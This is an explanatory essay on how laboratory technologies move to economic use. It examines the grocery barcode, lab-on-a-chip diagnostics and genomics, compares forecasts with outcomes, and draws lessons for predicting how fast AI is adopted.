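# What Overhyped Laboratory Technologies Teach About Forecasting AI Adoption Speed

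## From laboratory demonstration to economic use

Technology forecasters estimate when a new technology will work, who will use it and what difference it will make. Much of the difficulty is in predicting how long a laboratory success will take to visibly change output, jobs or costs. Lab-on-a-chip devices, which test tiny volumes of liquid in narrow channels, and genomics, the study of whole genomes, both worked in demonstrations years before they were widely used. Artificial intelligence now poses the same problem on a larger scale. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, matching people on one test after another. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of the firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

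The path from laboratory demonstration to economic use has several parts, which move at different speeds. It starts with a capability demonstration, a result showing that a technology can do a task under laboratory or test conditions. Someone then has to turn the result into a product. Adoption happens when a person or organisation starts using that product. Intensity of use is how much of their work adopters do with the product, and many buy it but barely use it. The last part is an effect on costs, output or employment that is large enough to measure. Diffusion is the spread of adoption and intensity of use through a whole population.

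### The barcode, link by link

The grocery barcode went through each of these links. *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena 2014) traces it to a 1949 patent application by Bernard Silver and Joseph Woodland, two graduate students in Philadelphia, for a pattern of concentric circles that stored product information. Nobody could read such a pattern reliably, and grocers had no common way of numbering their goods, so the idea went unused for twenty years. In July 1972, the electronics company RCA began the demonstration, testing a prototype scanner in a Kroger supermarket near Cincinnati. The industry chose a striped symbol from IBM in spring 1973, and in June 1974 a supermarket in Troy, Ohio, was using a scanner.

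Adoption then stalled because neither manufacturers nor supermarkets wanted to spend first. The consulting firm McKinsey had calculated that the system would pay for itself only if manufacturers marked at least three-quarters of their goods and about 8,000 supermarkets, a quarter of the total, installed scanners. Manufacturers moved sooner than supermarkets. The economists Basker and Simcoe matched barcode registrations to US Census records and found that by the end of the 1970s, registered firms accounted for 60% of employment in the food and drug industries.

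Shops had reasons to delay installing scanners. McKinsey had promised them quick savings on checkout labour and on putting prices on individual items. But by 1976 six states, responding to unions and consumer groups, required shops with scanners to keep pricing every item, which removed much of the second saving. Borrowing was expensive, and early scanners struggled with crumpled or wet labels. As Gerena recounts, the economists Nilotpal Das and James Mulligan found that the first shops to install scanners tended to be in richer areas, where customers would value a faster queue even if the shop saved nothing. Scanners did not lower shops' costs until the technology improved in the 1980s.

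How much shops used their scanners depended on how many products carried a barcode, since staff still had to key in prices by hand for goods without one. Kmart began requiring barcodes from its suppliers in 1983 and Walmart in 1987, and registrations spread through clothing, furniture and electronics. Basker and Simcoe date the economic effects, rapid growth of the big retail chains and the productivity gains that went with it, mainly to the 1990s and early 2000s. Over those thirty years, they write, organisations at both ends of the supply chain kept investing in other technology and in new ways of working. These are complementary assets, the equipment, data, skills, reorganised work and, in some trades, reimbursement rules that a technology needs before it brings economic gains.

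### When a technology counts as having arrived

The barcode arrived in the late 1970s if measured by a count of food manufacturers, and some fifteen or twenty years later if measured by retail productivity. Both dates are correct, so a forecaster who predicted "the barcode by 1980" was right or badly wrong depending on which measure the listener had in mind.

The apparent extent of AI adoption also depends on the measure, even within a single survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a forty-hour week. And 89% reported no effect on their firm's labour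 productivity over the previous three years. Differences in sampling cannot explain much of the gap between these figures, because the same executives answered every question.

*AI as Normal Technology* uses a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for models, trials of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the long adjustment afterwards. It compares a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that the technology assists with 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

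What it means for a firm to have "adopted AI" varies between surveys. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Part of the gap between 18% and 78% exists because large firms adopt more and employ more people. But that is probably the smaller part, because when researchers weighted the Census Bureau's figure for February 2024 by employment, it rose only from 5% to 9%. Wording accounts for some of the rest. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the main American survey used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services, while its European counterpart also asked about uses such as marketing. Changing the American question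 raised the reported rate.

More detailed measures put the date of economic use even later. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those they used generative AI for. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but usage did not exceed 70% for any task.

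### Four clocks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasts go wrong because research, hype, deployment and economic change happen on different time scales, and people switch between them without noticing.

Research takes ten to twenty years to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype takes months. Brooks saw the phrase "AI agents" emerge in mid-2025 and reach the sides of San Francisco's buses a year later. Software takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale, even though an extra copy costs nothing to make, because firms wait to see how others fare or decline to rebuild their business around it. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes even longer.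 Reshaping an economy, as electrification and container shipping did, takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

These are round numbers from cases that Brooks picked, and one of them fits badly: his own history of neural networks runs about seven decades, from a first model in 1943 to the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. He does allow that some ideas take much longer. A better-measured set of lags comes from energy research. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied thirteen products, including cars, mobile phones, cash machines and solar panels. They measured the time from the first laboratory test until use reached 20% of its eventual peak. The median was 32 years. The flat-screen LCD television was the quickest at 20 years, and the car took 69.

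The median lag was 18 years before first sale and another 18 from first sale to 20% of peak use. Eighteen years is close to Brooks's figure for deployment, but technologies varied widely. The video recorder went from launch to 20% of its peak in eight years, while the car took 46. Twenty years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but some technologies spread much faster. The choice of threshold also matters, since 20% of peak use is well short of mass adoption.

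People disagree about whether technologies now move from the laboratory to economic use faster. When a reader suggested to Brooks that generative AI might shorten the cycle to ten years, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. Gross and colleagues found that recent products seemed to spread faster, but they wanted a larger sample before trusting the trend. Their method also exaggerates it, because for products still growing they had to use the current market as the peak, which puts the 20% mark too low and makes the lag look short.

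### The shape of the spread

Technologies that spread usually follow an S-curve. Use grows slowly among a few enthusiasts, climbs steeply once ordinary buyers come in, and levels off as few potential buyers remain. According to a VoxEU column, studies of single inventions, such as hybrid corn on Midwestern farms, commonly find this pattern, though use can also level off because people switch to a newer technology, and some technologies take off far sooner than others. In 1962 the sociologist Everett Rogers named the successive groups of buyers innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards.

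There are two common explanations for the slow start. In the first, people learn about the technology from those who already use it, so a small number of users can reach only a small number of others. In the second, everyone may know about it, but firms differ in their aims and skills, and each adopts the technology when it becomes worthwhile for that firm. The barcode fits the second better, because grocers had all heard of it and those with time-pressed customers adopted it first. Each new scanner also made barcodes more useful to manufacturers, and each new barcode made scanners more useful to shops, an effect that neither explanation includes.

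A diffusion curve models adoption over time as an S shape that flattens at the saturation level. Early on, when a forecast would be most valuable, a technology that will eventually reach everyone can look much the same as one that will stay in a small niche.

Some technologies produce repeated gains rather than a single one. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads widely, prompts many further inventions, and keeps improving. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that turns mechanical power into electricity. Better lighting raised output per worker as it spread, and once every workplace had it, the growth stopped but output stayed permanently higher. The dynamo first replaced the belts that carried power from a central engine to each machine. Factory owners then found that they could rearrange the whole building, and the equipment kept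 getting better and cheaper, so one round of gains overlapped with the next. Baily and colleagues judge that generative AI meets all three conditions, but warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies. Their classification helps forecasters judge how long the gains might last, but is of very little help in predicting when they will begin.

### Three ways to miss

The projection gap is the difference between what someone forecast for a technology by a given date and what had happened by then. The gap appears when a technology never arrives, arrives late, or arrives but stays in a narrower use than its promoters described.

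Hyperloop, a scheme to shoot passenger capsules through a tube with most of the air pumped out, never arrived, and Brooks reports that every company formed to build it has closed. Linux was late. For the narrow form, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil has a list of inventions that looked set to dominate and did not, which Rao, in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, describes in a review of Smil's book: airships, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. (Smil's remaining category, inventions such as leaded petrol that spread widely and proved harmful, is a failure of another sort, and a forecast of sales would have got it right.)

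Each form of overhype needs its own correction. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects 60% of hospitals to be using some new device by 2036. If one such device in three never reaches the market, the forecaster should multiply by two-thirds and say 40%, although actual use will be either 60% or zero. If such devices run ten years behind schedule, the forecaster should keep the 60% but move the date to 2046. If the device suits only one hospital in five, use will stop at 20%, however much time passes. Adding a decade to every forecast, the usual advice to optimists, corrects only the second error.

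Gross and colleagues deliberately left out technologies that failed, so their median lag of 32 years measures how long successful technologies took, not how likely a technology is to succeed. Their measure also does not show how widely a technology was adopted. They count nuclear power as a commercial success because French reactors reached 20% of their eventual capacity, whereas Smil counts nuclear fission as an unfulfilled promise because he compares it with what people expected of it.

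Narrowing may be the most predictable of the three. *Failed technology futures*, a historical survey of how people expected information technology to affect traffic and transport, treats the shift from sweeping promises to modest assessments as a normal part of how technologies develop. If so, for any technology, a forecast made in the excitement after a demonstration should be discounted more than one made ten years later.

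Technologies that never arrive, arrive late or stay narrow look alike while they are developing. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk showing a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later no one could buy a ride in a self-driving car, and a sensible observer might have concluded that the technology would never arrive. By August 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number beside the city's other cars. That number fits either a late arrival with most of its growth ahead or a narrow technology that will end as a taxi service in some cities. To tell which, a forecaster has to find out whether growth is held back by limits on where the cars can work or by the slow process of building supply chains, getting licences and setting up customer support.

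## Lab-on-a-chip: what was projected and what was adopted

A lab-on-a-chip is a piece of plastic, glass or silicon, often no bigger than a microscope slide, with channels narrower than a millimetre. It takes a drop of blood through steps that a technician would otherwise do by hand. In a test for a virus, the chip breaks the virus open, extracts the genetic material, copies it until there is enough to detect, and then detects it, often with a dye that glows.

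Lab-on-a-chip devices depend on the way liquids behave at this scale. *The present and future role of microfluidics in biomedical research* (Sackmann, Fulton and Beebe) explains this behaviour with the Reynolds number, which compares a liquid's momentum with its viscosity and rises with speed and channel width. Above about 2,000, flow becomes turbulent. Water moving at a millimetre a second through a channel a tenth of a millimetre wide has a Reynolds number of about 0.1, so two streams in the same channel flow side by side and mix only as molecules drift across. Engineers can therefore predict quite precisely which chemicals will meet, and when. Surface tension also outweighs gravity in such narrow channels, so it can draw liquid along without a pump, as it does in home pregnancy tests.

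Lab-on-a-chip research took shape between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Its engineers borrowed their fabrication methods from the semiconductor industry, and *Efficient Development of Integrated Lab-On-A-Chip Systems Featuring Operational Robustness and Manufacturability* (Ducrée, 2019) traces much of their optimism to that industry too. Computer chips had improved for decades as manufacturers fit more components onto them, and labs-on-a-chip seemed likely to improve in the same way. They were expected to need less blood and fewer chemicals, finish tests in minutes, and work at a bedside or in a kitchen.

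In the late 1990s, when the American firm Caliper Technologies was developing a chip-based analyser, people talked of putting one in the home to test a small blood sample each morning and show the owner which foods and supplements to take that day. Technology Networks' *Microfluidics Evolution* reports that this product never reached the market. The instrument maker Agilent bought the technology and sold it to researchers as the Bioanalyzer, which checks the size and quality of DNA, RNA and protein samples.

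### The forecasts and the later figures

*Global Biochip Markets* (2010), a report by the market research firm BCC Research, projected that sales of lab-on-a-chip products would rise from $817 million in 2009 to $2.1 billion in 2014, or nearly 21% a year. Sales had grown 8% the year before.

The closest later figure from BCC Research covers all biochips. Lab-on-a-chip made up about a third of that category in 2009, and most of the rest was microarrays, slides that test for many genes or proteins at once. BCC expected the category to grow from $2.6 billion in 2009 to $5.9 billion by 2014, but its *Global Biochip Markets* (2016) puts the 2014 total at nearly $3.9 billion, two-thirds of the forecast. The true shortfall was probably larger, because BCC seems to have widened its definition of biochips after making the forecast. Its 2011 edition valued the 2010 market at $3.5 billion, a third more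 than the previous edition's figure for 2009, which is a large increase for one year. These totals don't show how much of the shortfall came from lab-on-a-chip.

BCC raised its forecast of annual growth from 12.7% in its 2007 edition to 17.7% in 2010, 19.5% in 2011, 30% in 2013 and 31.6% in 2016. Its estimates of the market's actual size hardly changed, at $3.9 billion for 2011 and nearly $3.9 billion for both 2013 and 2014. The 2007 forecast, which had the lowest growth rate, was the most accurate. It had put the 2013 market at $3.8 billion.

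The French market research firm Yole Développement allows a better check because it repeatedly forecast sales of microfluidic devices, meaning the chips and similar components themselves. *Microfluidics industry, on route to a mature market?* (2009) gives its first such forecast, Semiconductor Digest's *Microfluidics* (2011) the next, and LabOnline's *Microfluidic devices market report* (2013) a third. Electronic Specifier's *Microfluidic industry is well structured for growth* and KnowMade's *Microfluidics industry* give the starting values from later editions, which indicate what happened afterwards. Yole also forecast sales of finished point-of-care tests, which staff run beside the patient. LabMedica's *Microfluidic point of care diagnostics now a must have* gives that forecast, and the electronics trade association SEMI published Yole's later figure.

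| Forecast | What it counted | Forecast value | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCC, 2010 | All biochips | $5.9 billion in 2014 | Nearly $3.9 billion in 2014 |
| Yole, 2009 | Devices | Over $3 billion in 2014 | $1.4 billion in 2013, $2.56 billion in 2015 |
| Yole, 2011 | Devices | $4 billion in 2016 | $2.56 billion in 2015, $2.5 billion in 2017 |
| Yole, 2013 | Devices | $5.7 billion in 2018 | $2.5 billion in 2017 |
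| Yole, 2014 | Microfluidic point-of-care tests | $5.6 billion in 2019 | $4.5 billion in 2019 |

Yole may have changed what it counted as a device from one edition to the next, so these comparisons are rough. Still, every forecast was too high, and sales came to between half and four-fifths of the predicted value. Going by Yole's own numbers, device sales grew quickly, at about 16% a year between 2013 and 2017, but Yole had forecast 27%.

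Forecasts from different firms are much harder to compare. Labmate Online's *Promise of Multiple Benefits Underlines the Growing Popularity of Lab-on-chip and Microfluidics* (2010) reports that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan valued the European market at $666 million in 2008 and expected it to reach $1.62 billion by 2015. BCC valued the entire world market at $755 million in 2008. Europe did not account for nearly 90% of lab-on-a-chip sales, so the two firms must have been counting different things.

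The same problem makes the later totals seem to vindicate the forecasts. *Perspectives in translating microfluidic devices from laboratory prototyping into scale-up production* (Cong and Zhang, 2022) cites a Yole estimate of about $11 billion for 2019, far above anything in the table. But by then Yole was counting the finished products that reach the end user, not only the devices inside them. Its device figure for 2017 was $2.5 billion, and its product figure for 2018, in Yole Group's *Microfluidics applications are greatly diversifying creating new opportunities*, was $8.7 billion. The industry almost certainly did not more than triple in a year. The table shows the same effect: point-of-care tests alone sold for $1.6 billion in 2013, more than the $1.4 billion that Yole gave for all microfluidic devices that year.

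So like-for-like sales fell well short of the forecasts. The kinds of product that reached the market are a better guide than sales totals to whether the chips moved testing from the central laboratory to the bedside and the home, as people had promised.

### Papers and products

*A Systematic Analysis of Recent Technology Trends of Microfluidic Medical Devices* (Natu, Herbertson and colleagues, 2023) is the best inventory of what came to market in the United States. The team, staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, searched the agency's files from January 2015 to December 2021 for terms such as "microfluidics" and "lab on a chip". The search returned more than 10,000 submissions, some of which only cited an article containing a search term. The team kept devices that the FDA had cleared, approved or authorised, and left out the lowest-risk products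 and confidential filings. It also looked for devices in books, reviews and a literature search, because manufacturers do not all use the same terms. The final count was a little over 300.

Researchers had published hundreds of papers a year on microfluidics for two decades, while submissions to the FDA were fewer by orders of magnitude. That ratio is weak evidence that the technology underdelivered, because a paper costs far less than a product, one product can rest on many papers, and without the same ratio for other medical technologies nobody can say whether this one is unusual. Submissions also grew faster than papers, by 96% compared with 27% on the FDA team's moving averages for 2015 to 2019.

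Over 80% of the devices in the inventory were diagnostic, and about 35% were lateral flow strips, in which the sample soaks along a membrane and a coloured line shows the result. The first home pregnancy test went on sale in 1976 (Sachdeva, Davis and Saha, 2021, *Microfluidic Point-of-Care Testing*), so more than a third of the inventory uses a format older than the lab-on-a-chip field as people now know it. Benjamin Roussel of Yole, quoted by LabMedica, thought that simple strips worked perfectly well without any technology for managing fluids. Without the strips, the inventory contains about 200 chips of the kind originally promised.

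Few of those chips came from the material that academics favoured. In 1998 the Harvard chemist George Whitesides popularised a way of casting chips in PDMS, a clear, rubbery silicone. A university group could make a few cheaply, bond them to glass and squeeze the soft channels shut to form valves. Sackmann and colleagues credit PDMS with much of the field's growth. In the FDA inventory about 1% of devices used it, against 45% for hard plastics and 16% for glass. (Only about half the submissions described their materials, so the 1% is approximate, but the contrast is too large to come from missing data.)

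During the pandemic, average submissions rose by 132% in 2020 and 2021, and over 95% of the emergency authorisations in the data were for COVID-19. Natu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this jump comes from classification, since virtually every COVID-19 test uses a tiny sample and so could count as microfluidic. The rest looks real, because demand was enormous and the FDA's emergency route generally required less testing than its ordinary one. Devices that might have taken years to get from a feasibility study to the market got there much faster.

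### From fifty chips to ten thousand

A university group needs between 5 and 50 chips to test an idea, and PDMS is ideal for that. Preclinical and clinical studies need 100 to 1,000, and commercial production starts at more than 10,000. Cong and Zhang explain that factories mould chips from hard plastic, which differs from PDMS in its surface and in how much gas it lets through, so the team often has to redevelop a test that already worked. There is no standard method for joining the layers, coating the channels or loading the chemicals, and many chips fail. The whole process, including development of the instrument and chemicals, can take three to five years.

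The team cannot easily avoid this by starting with moulded plastic. Ducrée points out that moulds are expensive and early designs change constantly, so developers tend to use quick prototypes. But test results depend on the chip's surfaces, so prototype data may not hold for the final chip.

Adding steps to a chip also makes the whole test less reliable unless each step improves. Ducrée assumes that a test has *N* independent steps that each work with probability *X*, so the whole test works with probability *X* to the power *N*. Ten steps at 98% each give about 82%, and twenty steps need 99% each to match that. Computer chips, by contrast, gained value as engineers added components. Real steps are not fully independent, so these figures are approximate, but reliability still falls as steps are added. In reports of faulty devices that Natu and colleagues analysed, leaks, blockages and other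 flow problems made up 14% of failures in microfluidic devices and 6% in others. Manufacturers report such faults unevenly, so the difference is only suggestive.

Real samples are also hard to test. Blood varies from patient to patient in thickness and chemistry, and small samples may not contain the target. If a millilitre of blood holds 100 virus particles, a ten-microlitre drop holds one on average, and more than a third of such drops hold none. A good test for a rare target therefore has to start with a larger sample and concentrate it, which is hard to do in tiny channels.

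Except for the simplest strips, chips also usually need a reusable instrument for pumping, heating and optical detection, so the chemistry shrinks but the equipment still takes up bench space. Laboratories that already owned robots wanted new equipment to work with them. In 2010, Frost & Sullivan's analyst told manufacturers that their instruments should be as easy to add as plug-and-play devices.

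Standards could have made all this cheaper. Laboratory suppliers agreed long ago on the size of microscope slides and 96-well plates, so one firm's plate fits another firm's machine. When FDA staff wrote their review, the agency recognised no equivalent standards for microfluidics, and manufacturers adapted tests meant for larger devices or invented their own. Ducrée adds that many products serve separate markets, each too small to support specialist suppliers. Firms therefore built their own production lines, which kept the supplier base small. The missing standards and suppliers are complementary assets, and no single chip company could afford to create them all.

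Biologists often had little reason to switch to lab-on-a-chip devices. Sackmann and colleagues examined devices that track how cells move towards a chemical signal, a task unusually well suited to microfluidics. Several firms sold chips for it, with limited success. Most biologists kept using a simple two-chamber dish from 1962 and a family of viewing chambers that began in 1977. The viewing chambers are also microfluidic, with channels tens of micrometres wide, but biologists designed them for their own experiments. Sackmann and colleagues say engineers sometimes added complexity that biologists had not asked for.

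### Claros and Theranos

*Commercialization of microfluidic point-of-care diagnostic devices* draws on the experience of one firm, Claros Diagnostics, and concludes that "surprisingly few" lab-on-a-chip technologies had reached the market. Samuel Sia, a bioengineer who had worked in Whitesides's laboratory, co-founded Claros in 2004. Its first product used a finger-prick of blood to measure PSA, a protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Claros addressed many of the obstacles above by moulding its cartridges in plastic, storing the chemicals inside them and keeping the reader small. OPKO Health, a larger diagnostics company, bought Claros in 2011, and the FDA approved the PSA test in January 2019.

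The company took fifteen years from its founding to win American approval for one test of one protein, even though it had a sound design and, for more than half that time, a larger owner. Manufacturing therefore cannot fully explain the delay. A company also has to prove to a regulator, and then to doctors, that a finger-prick result is good enough to act on.

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed it could run a very wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ran most of its tests on other firms' conventional machines. It closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Forecasters can learn little about normal technical progress from a fraud, but Theranos does show that the 1990s vision was still believable, fifteen years after Caliper,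 to people who did not ask how a few drops could hold enough material for so many tests.

### The chips that sold

People in the field argued for years about whether microfluidics needed a "killer application", a use so much better than the alternatives that it would make the technology mainstream. In 2006 Whitesides urged researchers to choose a few first applications and develop them into products. In 2009 Holger Becker, a founder of a German chip manufacturer, wrote of hype and hubris in the search for a killer application. Sackmann and colleagues concluded in 2014 that none had yet emerged, and noted that 85% of microfluidics papers still appeared in engineering journals and 9% in biology and medicine journals.

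Several chips did succeed, with little publicity. The i-STAT, a handheld blood analyser, has been on sale since the early 1990s. A nurse puts two or three drops of blood into a cartridge, and sensors on a silicon chip measure salts and blood gases within minutes. Emergency and intensive care staff need those results faster than a central laboratory can send them. Abbott, a large medical company, bought the maker in 2004.

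GeneXpert, from the Californian firm Cepheid, does the harder job of finding the genetic material of a bacterium or virus in a raw sample. The user loads the sample into a plastic cartridge of chambers joined by a valve. The cartridge deals with the sample problem directly because it takes in far more than a drop, and the machine washes the sample and concentrates the target before copying and detecting it. Hospitals can buy different cartridges for tuberculosis, HIV, chlamydia or COVID-19 and run them all on the same machine. *Point-of-care testing in the diagnosis of infectious diseases* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,383 women in four countries in which GeneXpert's tests for three sexually transmitted infections were over 96% specific, meaning that fewer than 4% of uninfected women got a positive result. Developers of a newer rapid test now measure their prototype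 against GeneXpert as the industry standard.

Droplet chips succeeded in research. One stream of water carries single cells, another carries tiny beads, and oil cuts the flow into thousands of droplets, many of them holding one cell and one bead. Each bead labels its cell's genetic messages with a DNA barcode, so researchers can sequence everything together and still tell which message came from which cell. Two groups published the method in 2015, and the company 10x Genomics was selling an instrument for it the following year, which is very quick for this field. Biologists wanted to study cells one at a time, sequencing was already cheap, and older methods of handling thousands of cells separately were slow and expensive.

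All three come as a cartridge or chip that works only with the maker's own instrument, so each instrument sold brings years of repeat sales. Their makers sold them to professionals who already had the problem each product solved and a budget for the result. None depended on home users, and none put a whole laboratory on a chip, because each still needed a separate instrument to run it.

These traits are not enough to predict success, because a list of what successful products share doesn't show how many failed products shared it too. Like Claros, Cue Health, an American firm that sold molecular COVID-19 tests for home use, had a cartridge and a reader. Yole Group's *Status of the Microfluidics Industry 2024* (2024) still ranked Cue as the leader in consumer diagnostics, a declining market, although the company had shut down that May.

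The owner's size seems to matter more reliably. Fang and colleagues find that commercial successes such as GeneXpert and BioFire's FilmArray, which tests for about twenty respiratory pathogens at once, mostly belong to big companies, while many chips from universities never become products. Big companies can pay for moulds, trials and a sales force. They can also buy test makers, as the drug and diagnostics company Roche did in 2014 when it paid $275 million for IQuum, which made a fast cartridge test.

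### The field in 2026

The pandemic expanded the whole microfluidics industry and led forecasters to overestimate its later growth. Yole analyst Clyde Midelet put the global market at $9.9 billion in 2019 and $18.1 billion in 2021. Yole Group's *Microfluidics industry* then projected $32 billion for 2027. The 2024 edition put the market at $18 billion in 2023 and projected growth of only 2.6% a year, to almost $22 billion in 2029. Even that total is inflated, because Yole had added inkjet printing, whose print heads also push liquid through tiny channels.

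Home testing has arrived, mostly through lateral flow strips, which are older than lab-on-a-chip technology. Fang and colleagues (October 2026) describe the strips as the most mature and widely used form of point-of-care testing. In October 2024 the FDA authorised the first over-the-counter strip in the United States that tests for COVID-19 and influenza A and B, with results in about fifteen minutes. Several companies now sell home tests for other respiratory viruses. Researchers once hoped that chips made from patterned paper would bring cheap laboratory testing to poor countries, but a 2026 review of nearly 100 reports found very few chips that took a real clinical sample and returned a finished result.

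Lab-on-a-chip adoption was slow compared with the forecasts, but less so compared with the median of 32 years that Gross and colleagues found between a first laboratory test and a fifth of peak use. For an idea from about 1990, that would mean around 2022, and by then cartridge tests were routine in many hospitals.

Yole's analysts now describe tiny channels that carry coolant through computer chips as a particularly promising new application, and they expect generative AI to raise demand for them.

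## Genomics: what was projected and what was adopted

Lab-on-a-chip sales fell short of forecasts partly because the chips were hard to manufacture. DNA sequencing, by contrast, became cheap years before leaders in genomics had expected, but doctors adopted it much more slowly than those leaders had promised.

Most of the promises date from the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In June 2000 its scientists announced a working draft jointly with a private rival, Celera Genomics, and they finished the sequence in 2003, two years early. Francis Collins, the physician who led the American side, repeatedly predicted in public what medicine would look like in 2010, 2020 and 2030. Few technologies have such specific forecasts from someone so well informed, and both critics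 and supporters have since checked how accurate they were.

### The predictions

In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) described an imaginary patient in 2010. John is 23, smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol. He takes 15 genetic tests from one cheek swab and learns a week later that his risk is six times the average for lung cancer and four times the average for colon cancer. His doctor picks a cholesterol drug to suit his genes and plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. Shaken by the lung cancer result, John joins a support group and quits smoking. Collins invented some of the genes in John's results because nobody had found them yet.

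The CDC's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied that Collins was optimistic about the data doctors would have by 2010, and pointed out that there was little investment in the studies needed to produce that data.

The White House announcement of the draft genome went further and gave no dates. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), President Bill Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Craig Venter, Celera's president, saw at least the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". At the press briefing that followed, a reporter asked when the breakthroughs would start. Venter answered that nobody could predict which diseases would come first, and that the ones people cared about most might take longest. Collins did give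 a date, saying that within ten years anyone in the room could have the chance to learn which genetic conditions they were at risk for.

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, set out a longer timetable. By 2010 they expected predictive tests for many common conditions. By 2020 they expected doctors to check patients' genes routinely before prescribing many drugs, companies to launch "designer drugs" for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and laboratories to profile every tumour so that doctors could match the treatment to it. Collins (2010), in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*, showed science writers lists of predictions up to 2030, including an average lifespan of 90 by that year. In 2021 the trade magazine GEN asked specialists to assess these forecasts, including one that a complete genome would cost under $1,000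 by 2030.

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Congress passed one in 2008 | Met |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available | 2010 | Fertility clinics offered it | Met |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | Access was unequal | Met |
| Ways to reduce risk for several testable conditions | 2010 | Closer screening for inherited breast and colon cancer, for example | Met |
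| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Useful tests mainly for strongly inherited conditions | Narrower |
| Many family doctors practising genetic medicine | 2010 | Doctors still uneasy interpreting results in 2021 | Unmet |
| Gene testing standard before prescribing many drugs | 2020 | "Relatively rare" in 2021 | Unmet |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Gene-based drugs mostly for cancers and rare diseases | Narrower |
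| Every tumour profiled and treated to match | 2020 | Many tumours profiled, few with a matching drug | Narrower |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Psychiatrists still diagnose from symptoms | Unmet |
| A genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | A manufacturer claimed it in 2014 | Met early |
| Average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | About 79 in the United States in 2024 | Far off |

The forecasts for 2010 did much better than those for 2020, only partly because they looked ten fewer years ahead. Most of the 2010 items needed something to exist or Congress to pass a law. The one clear miss for 2010 needed large numbers of ordinary doctors to change how they worked. Nearly everything on the 2020 list needed that too, or needed genes to influence common diseases more than they turned out to.

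### Two verdicts on the same forecasts

In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), Collins reviewed his six predictions for 2010 and judged that all had come true "with some caveats". In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), Joyner and Paneth examined a diagram from Collins's 1999 lecture that showed six steps from finding disease genes to new tests and treatments. They concluded that each step had delivered little or had worked only in niches.

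Collins disagrees with Joyner, an anaesthesiologist, and Paneth, an epidemiologist, mainly about what counts as success. He asked whether the tests existed, while they asked whether patients were better off for them. The verdict also depends on how the forecast was worded. The list that Collins graded included tests for "a dozen conditions", which is easy to satisfy with rare inherited disorders. In the version he published with McKusick, the forecast was for tests for many *common* conditions, and it failed. In 2010 Collins wrote that the project's consequences for clinical medicine had been modest and that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) reports him saying that many of the early predictions had been hyped too soon.

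Joyner and Paneth also found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017), in *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, had plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland and found that the trends of the 1980s and 1990s continued after 2002. Measures of population health are a reasonable test of Clinton's promise but a poor test of genomics as a whole. Diagnosing a child's rare disease does not measurably change national life expectancy, and nobody knows how the trends would have gone without the project.

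### Cheap genomes and clinical use

The NHGRI, the US genome research institute that Collins used to run, has tracked what its sequencing centres spend. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and around $500 in 2022, where the official series ends. The institute compares this fall with Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years. At that pace, a genome would still have cost about $70,000 in 2022. The steepest fall began in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read millions of short DNA fragments at once.

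In 2000, Collins badly underestimated the fall in sequencing costs. In 2003 he called a $1,000 genome one of his institute's most audacious goals for the coming decade (Global Agenda, 2003). The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached it in 2014. Front Line Genomics reports that another manufacturer, Element Biosciences, announced a $100 genome in February 2026. Both figures come from manufacturers, which tend to count fewer costs than the institute does.

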